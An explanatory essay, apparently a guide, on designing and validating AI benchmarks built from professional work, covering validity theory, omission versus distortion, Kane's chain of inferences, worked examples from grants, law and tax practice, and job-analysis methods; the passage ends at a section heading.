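# Turning professional work into AI benchmarks: what to keep, what to simplify and how to check the result

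## From a job to a test: what gets left out and why it matters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers and outside testers run different AI systems on the same tasks and compare the scores. Earlier benchmarks for language models mostly set small exercises, such as answering a question about a paragraph or summarising a news story. Many newer ones take their tasks from professions such as law, tax, medicine and software engineering. People then use the scores to judge whether a system could do the job. How well the scores support that judgement depends on what the builders changed to turn the job into a test.

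### One job and one task

A public body that gives out grants has to judge how risky each applicant is before awarding money. Someone in the grants office writes the form reviewers use for this. GDPval, a benchmark of office deliverables, includes a task based on this work. The AI system is told to act as a federal grants manager, given some background and a set of reference files, and asked to produce a "Federal Applicant Risk Assessment Tool". Experts compare its document with a human professional's.

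A grants manager would recognise the task. Still, a good deal of the job has gone:

- Nobody is there to ask. A manager in an office can find out from the reviewers what was wrong with the last form, and can go back to them with a draft.
- The builders picked the files. In an office the manager has to find the current policy, and may find two versions of it, or none.
- Somebody else has already decided what to do first. The system never has to weigh a new form against an overdue reply to the auditors.
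- The document goes nowhere. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that nothing links it to an approval record, a filing step, a revision history or an audit trail.
- No grant depends on it. If the form misses a warning sign, no money goes astray and nobody has to explain why.

Hua and colleagues also name the parts of such a test. A *benchmark task* is one item given to the system, with its prompt, materials, tools, environment and expected submission. The *tested setting* is the version of the workplace that the benchmark supplies. The *work product* is what the system leaves for others to review, file, run or continue, including sources and notes as well as the visible text. A *work activity* is a kind of work that recurs across occupations, such as investigation or record-keeping, and is broader than a single operation but narrower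 than an occupation. The *supported claim* is the strongest statement about real work that a score justifies.

For the grants task, they claim only that the system can produce a specified compliance document from a fixed prompt. They do not accept the case as evidence about grant administration as a whole, and doing so would be hard to justify given the list above.

### What builders want from a test

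The *construct* is the ability or quality that a test's builders want to measure, such as competence at tax work. Nobody can observe competence directly, so the tasks stand in for it. *Validity* is how well evidence and argument support what people conclude from a score. This follows the definition in the American professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes and defends. On that definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so calling a test valid makes little sense without naming both. The same grants tasks might be good enough for choosing between two versions of a system but far from good enough for deciding whether the office still needs a manager.

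Builders also want high *coverage*, the share of the work that the tasks represent under a stated weighting. They want *fidelity*, meaning that each task closely reproduces the features of the real work that affect performance. And they want *tractability*, meaning that people can build, run and score the tasks cheaply and get the same result when they repeat a run.

Fidelity, coverage and tractability often conflict. One question from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark on a large collection of US Treasury Bulletins, illustrates this. The system has to find monthly defence spending for 1940 and 1953, bring in a consumer price index from outside the collection, correct for inflation and round the result. A program compares the final number with the answer key, which makes the test highly tractable. But an analyst would normally hand over something like a memo, with a table of the figures used and the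 formula, so that a colleague could check the result. Requiring the memo would increase fidelity, but an expert would have to read every submission. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the team can pay for twenty hours of an expert's time and that each memo takes an hour to mark. The team could then mark only twenty memos from one system, where the program could have marked thousands of answers, and twenty memos would cover only a small part of what analysts do. Broadening coverage also makes marking harder, because some of the work, such as clarifying a question with the person who asked it, has no answer key.

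Most academic benchmark builders have favoured tractability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against an answer key supplied at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and human ratings did so in 13.0%. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and the work-based benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so the balance may have shifted since.

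### The map as large as the country

The usual warning about all this is that "the map is not the territory". Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had settled in the United States, put it forward in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay by a map scholar, reprints the passages. Korzybski imagines a map that shows Dresden, Paris and Warsaw in that order from west to east, when the real order is Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. A traveller who trusts the map goes the wrong way, and if the traveller is fetching a doctor, somebody may suffer. Korzybski wrote that a map is not the territory, but that "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory", which is why it is useful.

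People often leave out the second half of that sentence. Mapping as Process traces the popular version to S. I. Hayakawa, who in 1939 removed the condition about structure and added that a map does not represent all of a territory. The omitted half is more useful to benchmark builders because it gives a standard that a small test can meet. A few dozen tasks can't reproduce a grants office, but they might rank systems in the same order as the office would, or show problems where the office would have them. A test that ranks two systems in the opposite order from the office is like a map that puts Paris east of Dresden.

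Two well-known stories describe map-makers who refuse to leave anything out. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a visitor called Mein Herr says that his country's map-makers tried six yards to the mile, then a hundred yards, and finally a mile to the mile. Nobody has ever unfolded the last map, because the farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight. Mein Herr's people now use the country as its own map, and he says it does nearly as well. In *On Exactitude in Science*, by the Argentine writer Borges, an empire's cartographers make a map that matches the empire point for point. Later generations find the map useless and leave it in the desert, exposed to the sun and the winters.

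Testing a system on everything a job involves would mean having it do the job, for example by putting it in a grants office for a year and observing it. Hua and colleagues hold that claims about productivity or local safety need this kind of evidence from actual deployment. But they also note that such studies are costly, often private and hard to compare across systems, and people want benchmarks mainly for comparison. Leaving things out can also make results easier to interpret. Elgin argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that scientists ought to neglect some features of what they study, because too much information hides the pattern they are after. Results from a year in one office would reflect the manager's patience, the age of the software and that year's applicants as well as the system's competence. A narrower test at least makes it possible to see where a failure came from.

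So a useful test has to leave things out, and the builders' problem is which things.

### Reading the score as a fact about the profession

Once the test exists, it is easy to forget that it leaves things out. *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) describes similar mistakes in science. People deliberately omit some features of a system, find the simplified description useful, and then infer that the omitted features do not exist. Or they calculate a summary statistic and start treating it as a separate thing with causal powers of its own. Philosophers call this mistake reification.

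Benchmark scores make both mistakes easy. Suppose a system scores 71 on a test labelled "legal" (an invented figure). The score is an average over tasks that somebody chose, and other tasks would have given a different average, but it is easy to read it as the amount of legal ability the system would bring to any legal job. Hua and colleagues find that labels such as "healthcare", "legal" and "software engineering" encourage this reading, since a high score may come from a few activities while the benchmark leaves out the others. For instance, SWE-bench is a set of real software issues with tests for the fixes, so a high score on it doesn't show whether the system can review a colleague's code. Bean and colleagues see a milder case in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but want more care when people treat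 the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

Even when a benchmark's tasks are well chosen, its score is not a direct measure of how well a system can do the job. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example from engineering. Multiplying the resistance of a 1:100 model ship towed through a tank by a hundred does not give the resistance of the real ship. The relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, and working it out takes thorough study. Likewise, passing 80% of a benchmark's tasks does not show that a system can do 80% of the job, and the relation between the score and the job has to be studied too.

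### Omission and distortion

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two ways people simplify. One is to leave features out, so that the description is incomplete but still literally true, as when a model of the planets gives their positions and ignores what they are made of. The other is to describe a thing as having features it clearly does not have, as when a model treats the planets as perfect spheres. Philosophers usually call the first abstraction and the second idealisation, but *omission* and *distortion* are plainer words.

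The Treasury question is a fairly clear case of omission. The bulletins and figures are real, but the question leaves out the rest of the analyst's product, so a score on such questions doesn't measure it. As an example of distortion, Bean and colleagues cite benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Numbers outside the competition are often harder to work with. The reviewers warned that a score on AIME problems alone would not predict performance on larger numbers, which language models found hard.

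Omission and distortion bias a score in different ways. Suppose the tasks cover a share *c* of a job, and a system succeeds at a fraction *p* of the covered work and a fraction *q* of the rest. Its success rate over the whole job is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*. A benchmark that only omits work gives a score of *p*, so anyone who takes that score for the whole job is wrong by (1 − *c*)(*p* − *q*). With invented figures of *c* = 0.6, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the true rate is 0.68 and the benchmark score is 0.80. That score is still correct if the claim is limited to the covered work. Now suppose a distortion, such as convenient numbers, makes the tasks easier and raises the score by 0.10. The score is then 0.90, which is wrong even for the covered work. Narrowing the claim corrects this error only if the claim is limited to work in which the numbers are always convenient.

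The direction of the error differs too. With omission it depends on whether the system is better or worse at the parts that the builders left out, and the benchmark contains no data on that. With distortion one can often guess. Tidy inputs push scores up, and an awkward answer format pushes them down. (The sum treats a job as an average over separate parts. Where one mistake ruins everything that comes after it, the gap between score and job can be larger.)

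In practice, omission often becomes distortion. Godfrey-Smith notes that leaving friction out of a mathematical model usually means imagining a world without friction. The same problem arises in benchmark tasks. A written description of grants work can leave out any mention of missing papers, but a task has to supply a folder that is either complete or incomplete. If the folder is complete, the system is working in an office where papers never go missing. As a rough rule, dropping a whole activity is omission, while removing the difficulties from an activity that stays in the test is distortion.

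Many tasks leave out some parts of the real job and replace others with imitations. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the system writes a script that uploads a file to cloud storage. The task omits access-control review, rollback and long-term monitoring. It also replaces Amazon's storage service with LocalStack, a program that imitates it on the tester's own machine. That substitution is probably harmless for this script, but it would matter for a task about outages.

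Benchmark builders can measure some distortions by undoing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "controlled" idealisations, where scientists remove the false assumptions one at a time. Similarly, builders can remove two papers from the folder, run the systems again and see how far the scores fall. But the entry also reports that some philosophers think certain distortions cannot be removed without dismantling the model. The absence of consequences looks like one of these, because if real applicants gained or lost grants based on the results, the benchmark would no longer be a test.

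In *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, Sánchez-Dorado calls abstraction a creative act that not only omits features but also orders them and makes new connections. When benchmark builders divide a grants office's work into tasks, they are also deciding where one piece of work ends and the next begins, and the people in the office might not recognise those divisions.

### Two threats to validity

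Testing specialists drew a related distinction by starting from test scores. Messick (1995), a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, named two threats to validity.

*Underrepresentation* means that the test misses part of the construct. For example, benchmarks often reduce investigation, the work of a fraud analyst or an epidemiologist, to finding the right document (retrieval). Hua and colleagues observe that an investigator also has to select among the evidence, reconstruct what happened, and keep a record that shows the basis for the finding. A system could get the top score on a retrieval benchmark and still do these other tasks poorly.

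*Irrelevant variance* occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review required a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. A system that works out a tax bill correctly but misplaces a bracket in its answer then scores the same as one that gets the bill wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries.

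These threats do not correspond one-to-one with omission and distortion. An omission causes underrepresentation only if the missing feature belongs to the construct; leaving out the colour of the grants office does no harm. Distortion can cause either threat. AIME's easy numbers remove a difficulty that belongs to arithmetic, while a compulsory format may add one that doesn't belong to tax. Whether the format belongs depends on the claim being made. If the construct is preparing returns for electronic filing, a misplaced bracket is a real failure, because the tax office's computer will reject the return.

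So nobody can say which simplifications do harm until somebody has said what the score is for, and this fixes where the work of building a benchmark has to start:

1. Write down the claim that the score has to support, and the decision that will rest on it.
2. Describe the work as people actually do it, before looking for anything that would make a neat task.
3. Choose which pieces of the work become tasks, and how much each counts.
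4. Decide for each task what to keep, what to leave out and what to replace with something convenient.
5. Divide the budget between realistic tasks and numerous ones.
6. Settle what counts as good work, and who or what will score it.
7. Compare the scores with performance in real work.
8. Revise the tasks as the profession and the AI systems change, and retire the benchmark once its scores no longer support the claim.

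## Stating what the score is meant to show

The grants task supplies a complete folder, and how much this simplification matters depends on how the office will use the score. If the office only wants to know which of two systems writes the clearer risk form, the simplification probably does little harm. If the office plans to let a system process applications alone, the task leaves out one of the most likely causes of trouble, an incomplete folder.

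Doctors face the same issue with clinical tests. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which is reliable and correlates strongly with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, testing leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. They still use the same test to follow patients after treatment, where it informs a different decision.

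### Four uses for a score

Someone who tracks progress wants to know whether this year's systems are better than last year's. DARPA, the US defence research agency, faced this question after AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building a system, and scoring on data that the competitors had not seen. Tracking progress requires the same tasks and scoring rule every year, and scores must be able to rise. Scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, can barely rise now that methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. The builders of a benchmark that tracks progress can give up a lot of realism, as long as systems that improve at the work also improve on the tasks.

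Buyers used benchmarks before AI researchers did. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to 1962, when the Auerbach Corporation began comparing computers on sample tasks so that customers didn't have to weigh up every feature of every machine. Someone buying an AI system needs tasks that resemble their own, with similar files and software. They need to know the level of the score as well as the ranking, since the best of five systems may still be worse than no system. They also need to know how long staff will spend checking the output, but most evaluations don't look at the people who use the system. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance and only 30% included any human-centred evaluation.

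A forecast of effects on jobs is a claim about whole occupations, so coverage matters most, and the weights should match how people in the occupation spend their time. The builders can't leave out client meetings just because meetings are hard to score, because a system that drafts well but can't handle a client changes the job differently from one that does both. Even full coverage would not be enough, since, as Hua and colleagues point out, performance in deployment also depends on adoption, infrastructure, governance and fit with the existing workflow. A forecaster can learn from a benchmark which activities a system can do, but not how many people a firm will employ afterwards.

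Judging a danger threshold differs from the other uses because the claim that needs support is often negative, such as that a system can't break into a company's network. The test then has to allow everything a determined attacker would have, including tools, time and repeated attempts. If the system succeeds on 2% of independent attempts (an invented figure), a buyer who gives it one try at each job will call it useless. But an attacker who can make a hundred attempts, and can recognise a successful one, has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. Bean and colleagues cite a real evaluation in which the highest scores came from outputs that the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to.

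Simplifications also work differently here. A system that fails to break into a tidy network with no defenders would most likely fail against a real one, so an easy version of the task can support the claim that the system can't do the real task. Success on the easy version would not prove danger, but it would be a reason to test further. A buyer can't rely on an easy version in the same way, because success on tidy files is weak evidence of success on messy ones. However, a fussy answer format that would only annoy a buyer could make a dangerous system fail the test and look harmless.

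### The chain from performance to decision

Once builders have decided how a score will be used, they can write out the reasoning that connects the score to that use. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the testing literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing between them. He feared that people would collect whatever was easiest. He proposed listing every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, which he called the *interpretive argument*, and then gathering evidence on the most doubtful parts.

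Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college clearly assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes, perhaps without anyone having thought to write it down, that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course. If the remedial course is useless, the college will place students badly however accurate the test is. Kane thought such hidden assumptions were especially troublesome.

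Cook and Hatala set out four inferences from Kane's later work: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. To illustrate how each may fail, suppose a law firm builds a benchmark of 200 commercial leases in which a system has to find the clauses that put the tenant at risk.

*Scoring* turns what the system did into a number, on the assumption that the number captures the important aspects of the performance. Two of the firm's lawyers write the answer key. If they miss a risky clause that the system finds, the program will count a correct finding as a false alarm. The firm can check for this by having a third lawyer read a sample of the answers marked as errors.

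*Generalisation* leads from the score on these leases to the score that the system would get on a wider set of similar leases. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the mathematics. If ℓ measures how far the system's answer f(x) on a task x is from the correct answer y, the benchmark yields the average error over its n tasks,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the firm wants the expected error over all the tasks that might have come up,

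R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The average is a good estimate if the test data are independent of the system, the tasks are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but the firm may then need more tasks. The inference fails if the leases were in the system's training data, or if the firm used whichever leases it happened to have. If the system passes on 70% of 200 randomly drawn leases, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Two thousand leases from a single landlord would give a much narrower margin, but the estimate would apply only to that landlord's leases.

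*Extrapolation* is the step from test tasks to real work. It assumes that the system would perform similarly under real conditions. In the firm, a client may send a side agreement halfway through the review, or a partner may ask why clause 14 matters, but the benchmark includes neither event. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a software fix could pass a benchmark's tests and still fall short of what developers expected. Kane saw no sharp line between extrapolation and generalisation, because testers rarely sample at random from everything they want to draw conclusions about.

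The *decision* is the last link. It assumes that the measured performance is a sensible basis for acting, which depends partly on values and consequences, so it can be wrong even when every earlier link holds. Suppose the system finds 90% of the risky clauses and junior lawyers find 85%, both in the test and in real work. The firm buys the system, and the juniors stop reading leases. Previously, a partner caught most of what the juniors missed because the juniors asked about clauses that puzzled them. Now nobody asks, and the firm misses more risky clauses than before.

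In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane points out that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it. Rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation either, so the law firm's mistake is no reason to doubt that the system finds 90% of the clauses.

Evidence is often stronger for some of the four links than for others. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, a study of a checklist for surgical teams, examined each link. The checklist's observable yes-or-no items supported scoring, and agreement between independent raters supported generalisation. The use of a working surgical robot and a modest correlation with another measure of skill partly supported extrapolation. The decision link had the weakest support, and the researchers concluded that the checklist was good enough for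 giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them. AI benchmark builders could report their results in the same way, which would tell a buyer more than a statement that the benchmark is "validated".

Builders also cannot use evidence that supports one use of a score to justify another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students have the minimum competence to pass a period of training in paediatrics. Evidence for that use would not justify using the exam to license paediatricians.

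### From a vague concept to an instrument

The law firm's chain starts from the idea of reviewing a lease well, and lawyers may disagree about what that means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same difficulty as social scientists who measure democracy or ideology. They recommend a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), Adcock and Collier thought that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the concepts they were supposed to reflect. The framework has four levels, which in the firm's case might look like this:

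- The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by good lease review, including speed, tact towards the landlord's lawyers and knowing which risks aren't worth a fight.
- The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition tied to things that someone can observe. The firm might settle on finding every clause that could cost the tenant more than the rent, ranking the clauses by likely cost and proposing new wording.
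- The *instrument* is whatever produces the numbers: the 200 leases, the answer key, the marking guide and the rule for combining marks.
- The *measurements* are the scores that a particular system gets.

Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, rely on crowdworkers but give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have decided differently. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning also differ in what they are meant to capture. MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind and FrontierMath with possible contributions to mathematical research, so two systems could rank in opposite orders on them without either result being wrong.

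A separate definition also lets more people take part. A property lawyer who has never read scoring code can still object that the firm's definition ignores the tenant's right to leave early. Wallach and colleagues give a similar example about a test for text that demeans social groups: people with disabilities might point out that the definition omits the habit of calling them "inspirational". By contrast, a bug that drops one kind of demeaning text from the total is a fault in the instrument, and only someone who inspects the instrument will find it. Without a written definition, it is hard to tell these two kinds of mistake apart.

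Wallach and colleagues expect builders to go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. The firm may, for example, drop the proposed wording because marking it takes too long. That is reasonable if the firm also stops claiming that the benchmark measures redrafting. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, but say that high-stakes uses call for more.

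### Activity, setting and product

Wallach and colleagues' framework would suit almost any test. Hua and colleagues offer a three-step method more specific to work: naming the work activity, specifying the tested setting and scoring the work product.

Labels such as "legal" are too broad to name the activity being tested, and labels such as "retrieval" are too narrow. "Desktop task" identifies the equipment but doesn't specify the work. Such a task may involve searching, calculating and filing, so readers can't tell from a failing score which of them went wrong. Hua and colleagues prefer activities such as inspection, advising or record-keeping (they list 18), and want builders to state which parts of the activity the task leaves out or tests only weakly.

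For the setting, they ask builders to report four things:

- the materials, including whether any are irrelevant, outdated or contradictory, and whether the system has to find them;
- the tools, and whether changes made with them persist from one step to the next;
- the role, meaning what the system may decide, what it must leave to others and when it should refuse or ask for help;
- the stage of the workflow, such as drafting, review or filing, and what should exist at the end of it.

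The scoring should then be based on the product. If the task is to revise a document against its sources, a grader can judge the prose from one rewritten paragraph, but needs the whole revised document, including the tracked changes and citations, to check whether the system corrected the outdated claims and left the sound ones alone. Hua and colleagues want rubrics to cover whether the system used the right materials, stayed within its assigned role and left the next person what they need. A general mark for "quality" can hide a failure on any of these.

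They apply the method to one task each from GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE, and warn against judging a whole benchmark by its one task. The supported claims in the table follow their analysis. A hurried reader might make the claims in the right-hand column.

| Task | Supported claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: write a risk assessment form for federal grant applicants | The system can produce a specified compliance document from a fixed prompt and supplied files | The system can administer grants |
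| OfficeQA Pro: compare defence spending in 1940 and 1953 after inflation | The system can find figures in the Treasury Bulletins and calculate a numerical answer from them | The system can write an analysis that a colleague could check and reuse |
| APEX-SWE: write a script that uploads a file to cloud storage | The system can complete a specified integration task in the benchmark's software environment | The system can take responsibility for software that customers depend on |

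Hua and colleagues class the grants task mainly as inspection and design. Nobody updates an official record, so it counts as record-keeping only in that the form could support a later review. GDPval is fairly open about such limits and states that its tasks are computer-based, precisely specified and done in one go. The Treasury task combines record-keeping and analysis. The storage task has the strongest scoring of the three, since the script has to run and the file has to arrive in the right place. Adding a maintainer's review would bring it closer to the claim on the right.

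One task is weak evidence even for the supported claims that the system "can" do something. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation. A system with a true win rate of 50% against professionals would win at least four out of five comparisons about 19% of the time by luck (6 chances in 32). Hua and colleagues call their method a minimum structure for reporting and leave task sampling and the reliability of graders to others.

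A claim can also be too modest to be useful. Few people care whether a system can upload one file to an imitation of Amazon's storage service. Kane observes that ambitious claims tend to be more useful but are harder to validate. Builders should therefore start from the claim the user needs and work out what evidence it would require, rather than default to the safest wording. If they can't get that evidence, they should say so and make the smaller claim.

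### What published benchmarks do

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often academic builders take these steps. Builders defined what they were measuring for 78.2% of the benchmarks, but the 29 reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves roughly two benchmarks in five with a widely agreed definition. Sampling was weaker, with only 17.1% of the benchmarks using any random sampling. Builders took all their tasks from easily available datasets for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their tasks for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the papers a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead could be due to chance.

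About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, but this figure includes papers whose evidence was weak. The reviewers also had to use a lot of judgement. 46 papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are therefore less exact than they look, though the shortage of statistical testing is too large for that to matter.

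Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition excludes and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for other skills that affect the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare results with the original benchmark.
5. Prepare for contamination, where test tasks get into a system's training data, by checking for it and holding some tasks back.
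6. Use statistical methods to compare systems.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining each choice from definition to task to claim.

Their worked example is GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic benchmark. Its builders wrote new problems and reported variation over repeated runs, which satisfies several items, but they did no error analysis and held no tasks back. When other researchers tried models on fresh problems of the same kind, the models scored significantly lower, probably because the original problems had leaked into training data. In Kane's terms, the generalisation link failed, even though the problems were fine.

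Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, and suggest that builders publish the completed checklist with reasons for whatever they skipped. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 items of advice from 52 studies of good evaluation practice, but did not include the newer work on testing agents, the systems that act through tools over many steps. So builders of work-based benchmarks will often have to adapt the advice themselves.

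### The museum of everything

Some critics doubt that better definitions and statistics can justify the broadest claims about what benchmarks measure. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks said to measure general ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum is said to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms hold particular kinds of things, such as carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

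Raji and colleagues find the same fault in benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability. GLUE, a set of language tasks, was presented as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding. Its creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them partly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. This left two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase and four on inference, and the creators had no theory of how these add up to understanding a language. ImageNet, which tests the recognition of objects in pictures, drew 45% of its images from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, though its size made it look more complete than GLUE. Raji and colleagues don't think that more tasks or more countries would solve the problem, because a bigger collection would still be finite and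 made by particular people in a particular context.

But finiteness isn't the whole problem. A pollster can question a thousand voters and draw a sound conclusion about millions, because the pollster knows who the voters are and can choose among them at random. Nobody has a list of all the acts that count as understanding language, so nobody can sample them at random and meet the sampling condition in Freiesleben and Zezulka's account. The law firm does have a list of the leases it reviewed last year. A random sample from that list supports a claim about those leases, with a margin of error, and the museum argument doesn't undermine that claim. Raji and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context, and other methods, such as error analysis and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, for investigating broader abilities.

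Researchers disagree more about whether a score can support claims broader than performance on the leases but narrower than general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka think ImageNet scores can support a claim about progress in image classification generally, provided that researchers state and defend the extra assumptions linking ImageNet to other image problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is much harsher about current practice, calling many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". It objects that evidence of validity is missing, and builders can answer this objection by supplying that evidence. The museum argument is a stronger objection when nobody can say what the tasks are a sample of.

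Professions such as law and medicine have boundaries, licensing bodies and plenty of records, but no firm or hospital keeps a complete list of what its people do, and much of the work is never recorded. Anyone who wants to make a claim about a profession therefore has to find out what the work consists of before choosing tasks.

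## Describing the work before choosing tasks

The next few steps use an invented tax practice, with invented figures, as an example. The practice is small and prepares returns for households and local shops, and its owner wants to know how much of the preparers' work an AI system could do. A benchmark builder would be safer finding out what the preparers do before writing any tasks. Otherwise they would probably write tax questions with neat answers, because those come to mind first, and the preparers may spend little of their time on such questions. Psychologists and exam designers call the study of what workers do *job analysis*, and their methods differ mainly in where the information comes from.

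### Task lists and ratings

The cheapest source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file, which links tasks to occupations, has 18,797 entries. For tax preparers, O*NET OnLine lists twelve tasks, among them interviewing clients, checking forms that others have prepared, working out the fee and scheduling appointments. Someone writing tax questions might well forget the last two. But the statements are general, and some are old. One describes preparers computing tax "using adding machines or personal computers", wording that also appears in an older archived copy of the page, *Summary Report for Tax Preparers*. None of the twelve mentions answering a letter from the tax authority.

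O*NET also asks respondents to mark which tasks are relevant to their job, then rate those tasks for frequency on a seven-point scale and for importance on a five-point scale, according to the National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010). The scales don't include examples of what a 3 or a 5 means, so a cautious respondent and a confident one may rate the same task differently. Where workers are hard to find, O*NET surveys occupation experts instead. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires these experts to have at least a year in the occupation and five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor.

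A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is 3 or more. A task below 67% relevance is supplemental, however important it is to the people who do it. Dealing with an audit could be classed as supplemental, for instance, if most preparers never face one. Small samples can also make the classification uncertain. The ratings for survey researchers, for example, come from 25 or 26 people. If they were a random sample, the margin of error around 67% would be about 18 percentage points.

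Licensing bodies use a similar method, the *practice analysis*, to decide what goes into an exam. A panel of practitioners drafts a list of tasks, a larger group rates each one for frequency and importance, and the panel turns the ratings into a *blueprint*, which sets each area's share of the exam. CETE's *Behavioral and Cognitive Strategies* (2019), a brief from a training centre at Ohio State University, recommends analysing the tasks rated important more closely.

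The panel also has to choose a formula for combining the ratings, and this choice can change the weights a lot. Suppose preparers rate matching bank statements 5 for frequency and 2 for importance, and rate answering letters from the tax authority 1 for frequency and 5 for importance. The letters get a third of the two tasks' combined weight if the panel multiplies the ratings, 46% if it adds them, and 71% if it uses importance alone. The ratings don't show which formula is right, since a 5 for frequency doesn't mean five times as often as a 1.

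Exam blueprints also omit skills that examiners assume every candidate has. Examiners for a tax licence, for example, have no reason to test whether candidates can read a crumpled receipt or phone a client back. An AI system might be unable to do either, and a benchmark that copies the exam's blueprint would not detect this.

### Critical incidents

Ratings give little idea of how work goes wrong. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes a method for finding out, which the psychologist John Flanagan developed during the Second World War. He asked combat veterans to describe events that had helped or harmed a mission, and asked pilots to recall a time when they had felt disoriented in the air. He defined an incident as any observable behaviour complete enough to support a conclusion about the person, so it need not be an emergency.

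In the tax practice, the builder might ask each preparer about the last return that went wrong and the last one that somebody rescued, including what led up to each, what the person did and what happened next. Usability BoK, a reference site for usability specialists, points out that incidents can also come from records, and an investigator may concentrate on those that caused serious loss. The practice's records would include amended returns, penalty notices and complaints.

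Twenty incidents would give the builder a good idea of which decisions the test must include. They would not show how common those decisions are, because people remember dramatic cases and errors that nobody noticed produce no incidents. Collecting incidents also misses much of the work that goes smoothly because somebody adjusted to trouble in time. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, therefore showed experts complex but ordinary situations, with several tasks and interruptions at once, and asked them to reflect on those instead of recalling a critical incident.

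### What experts leave out

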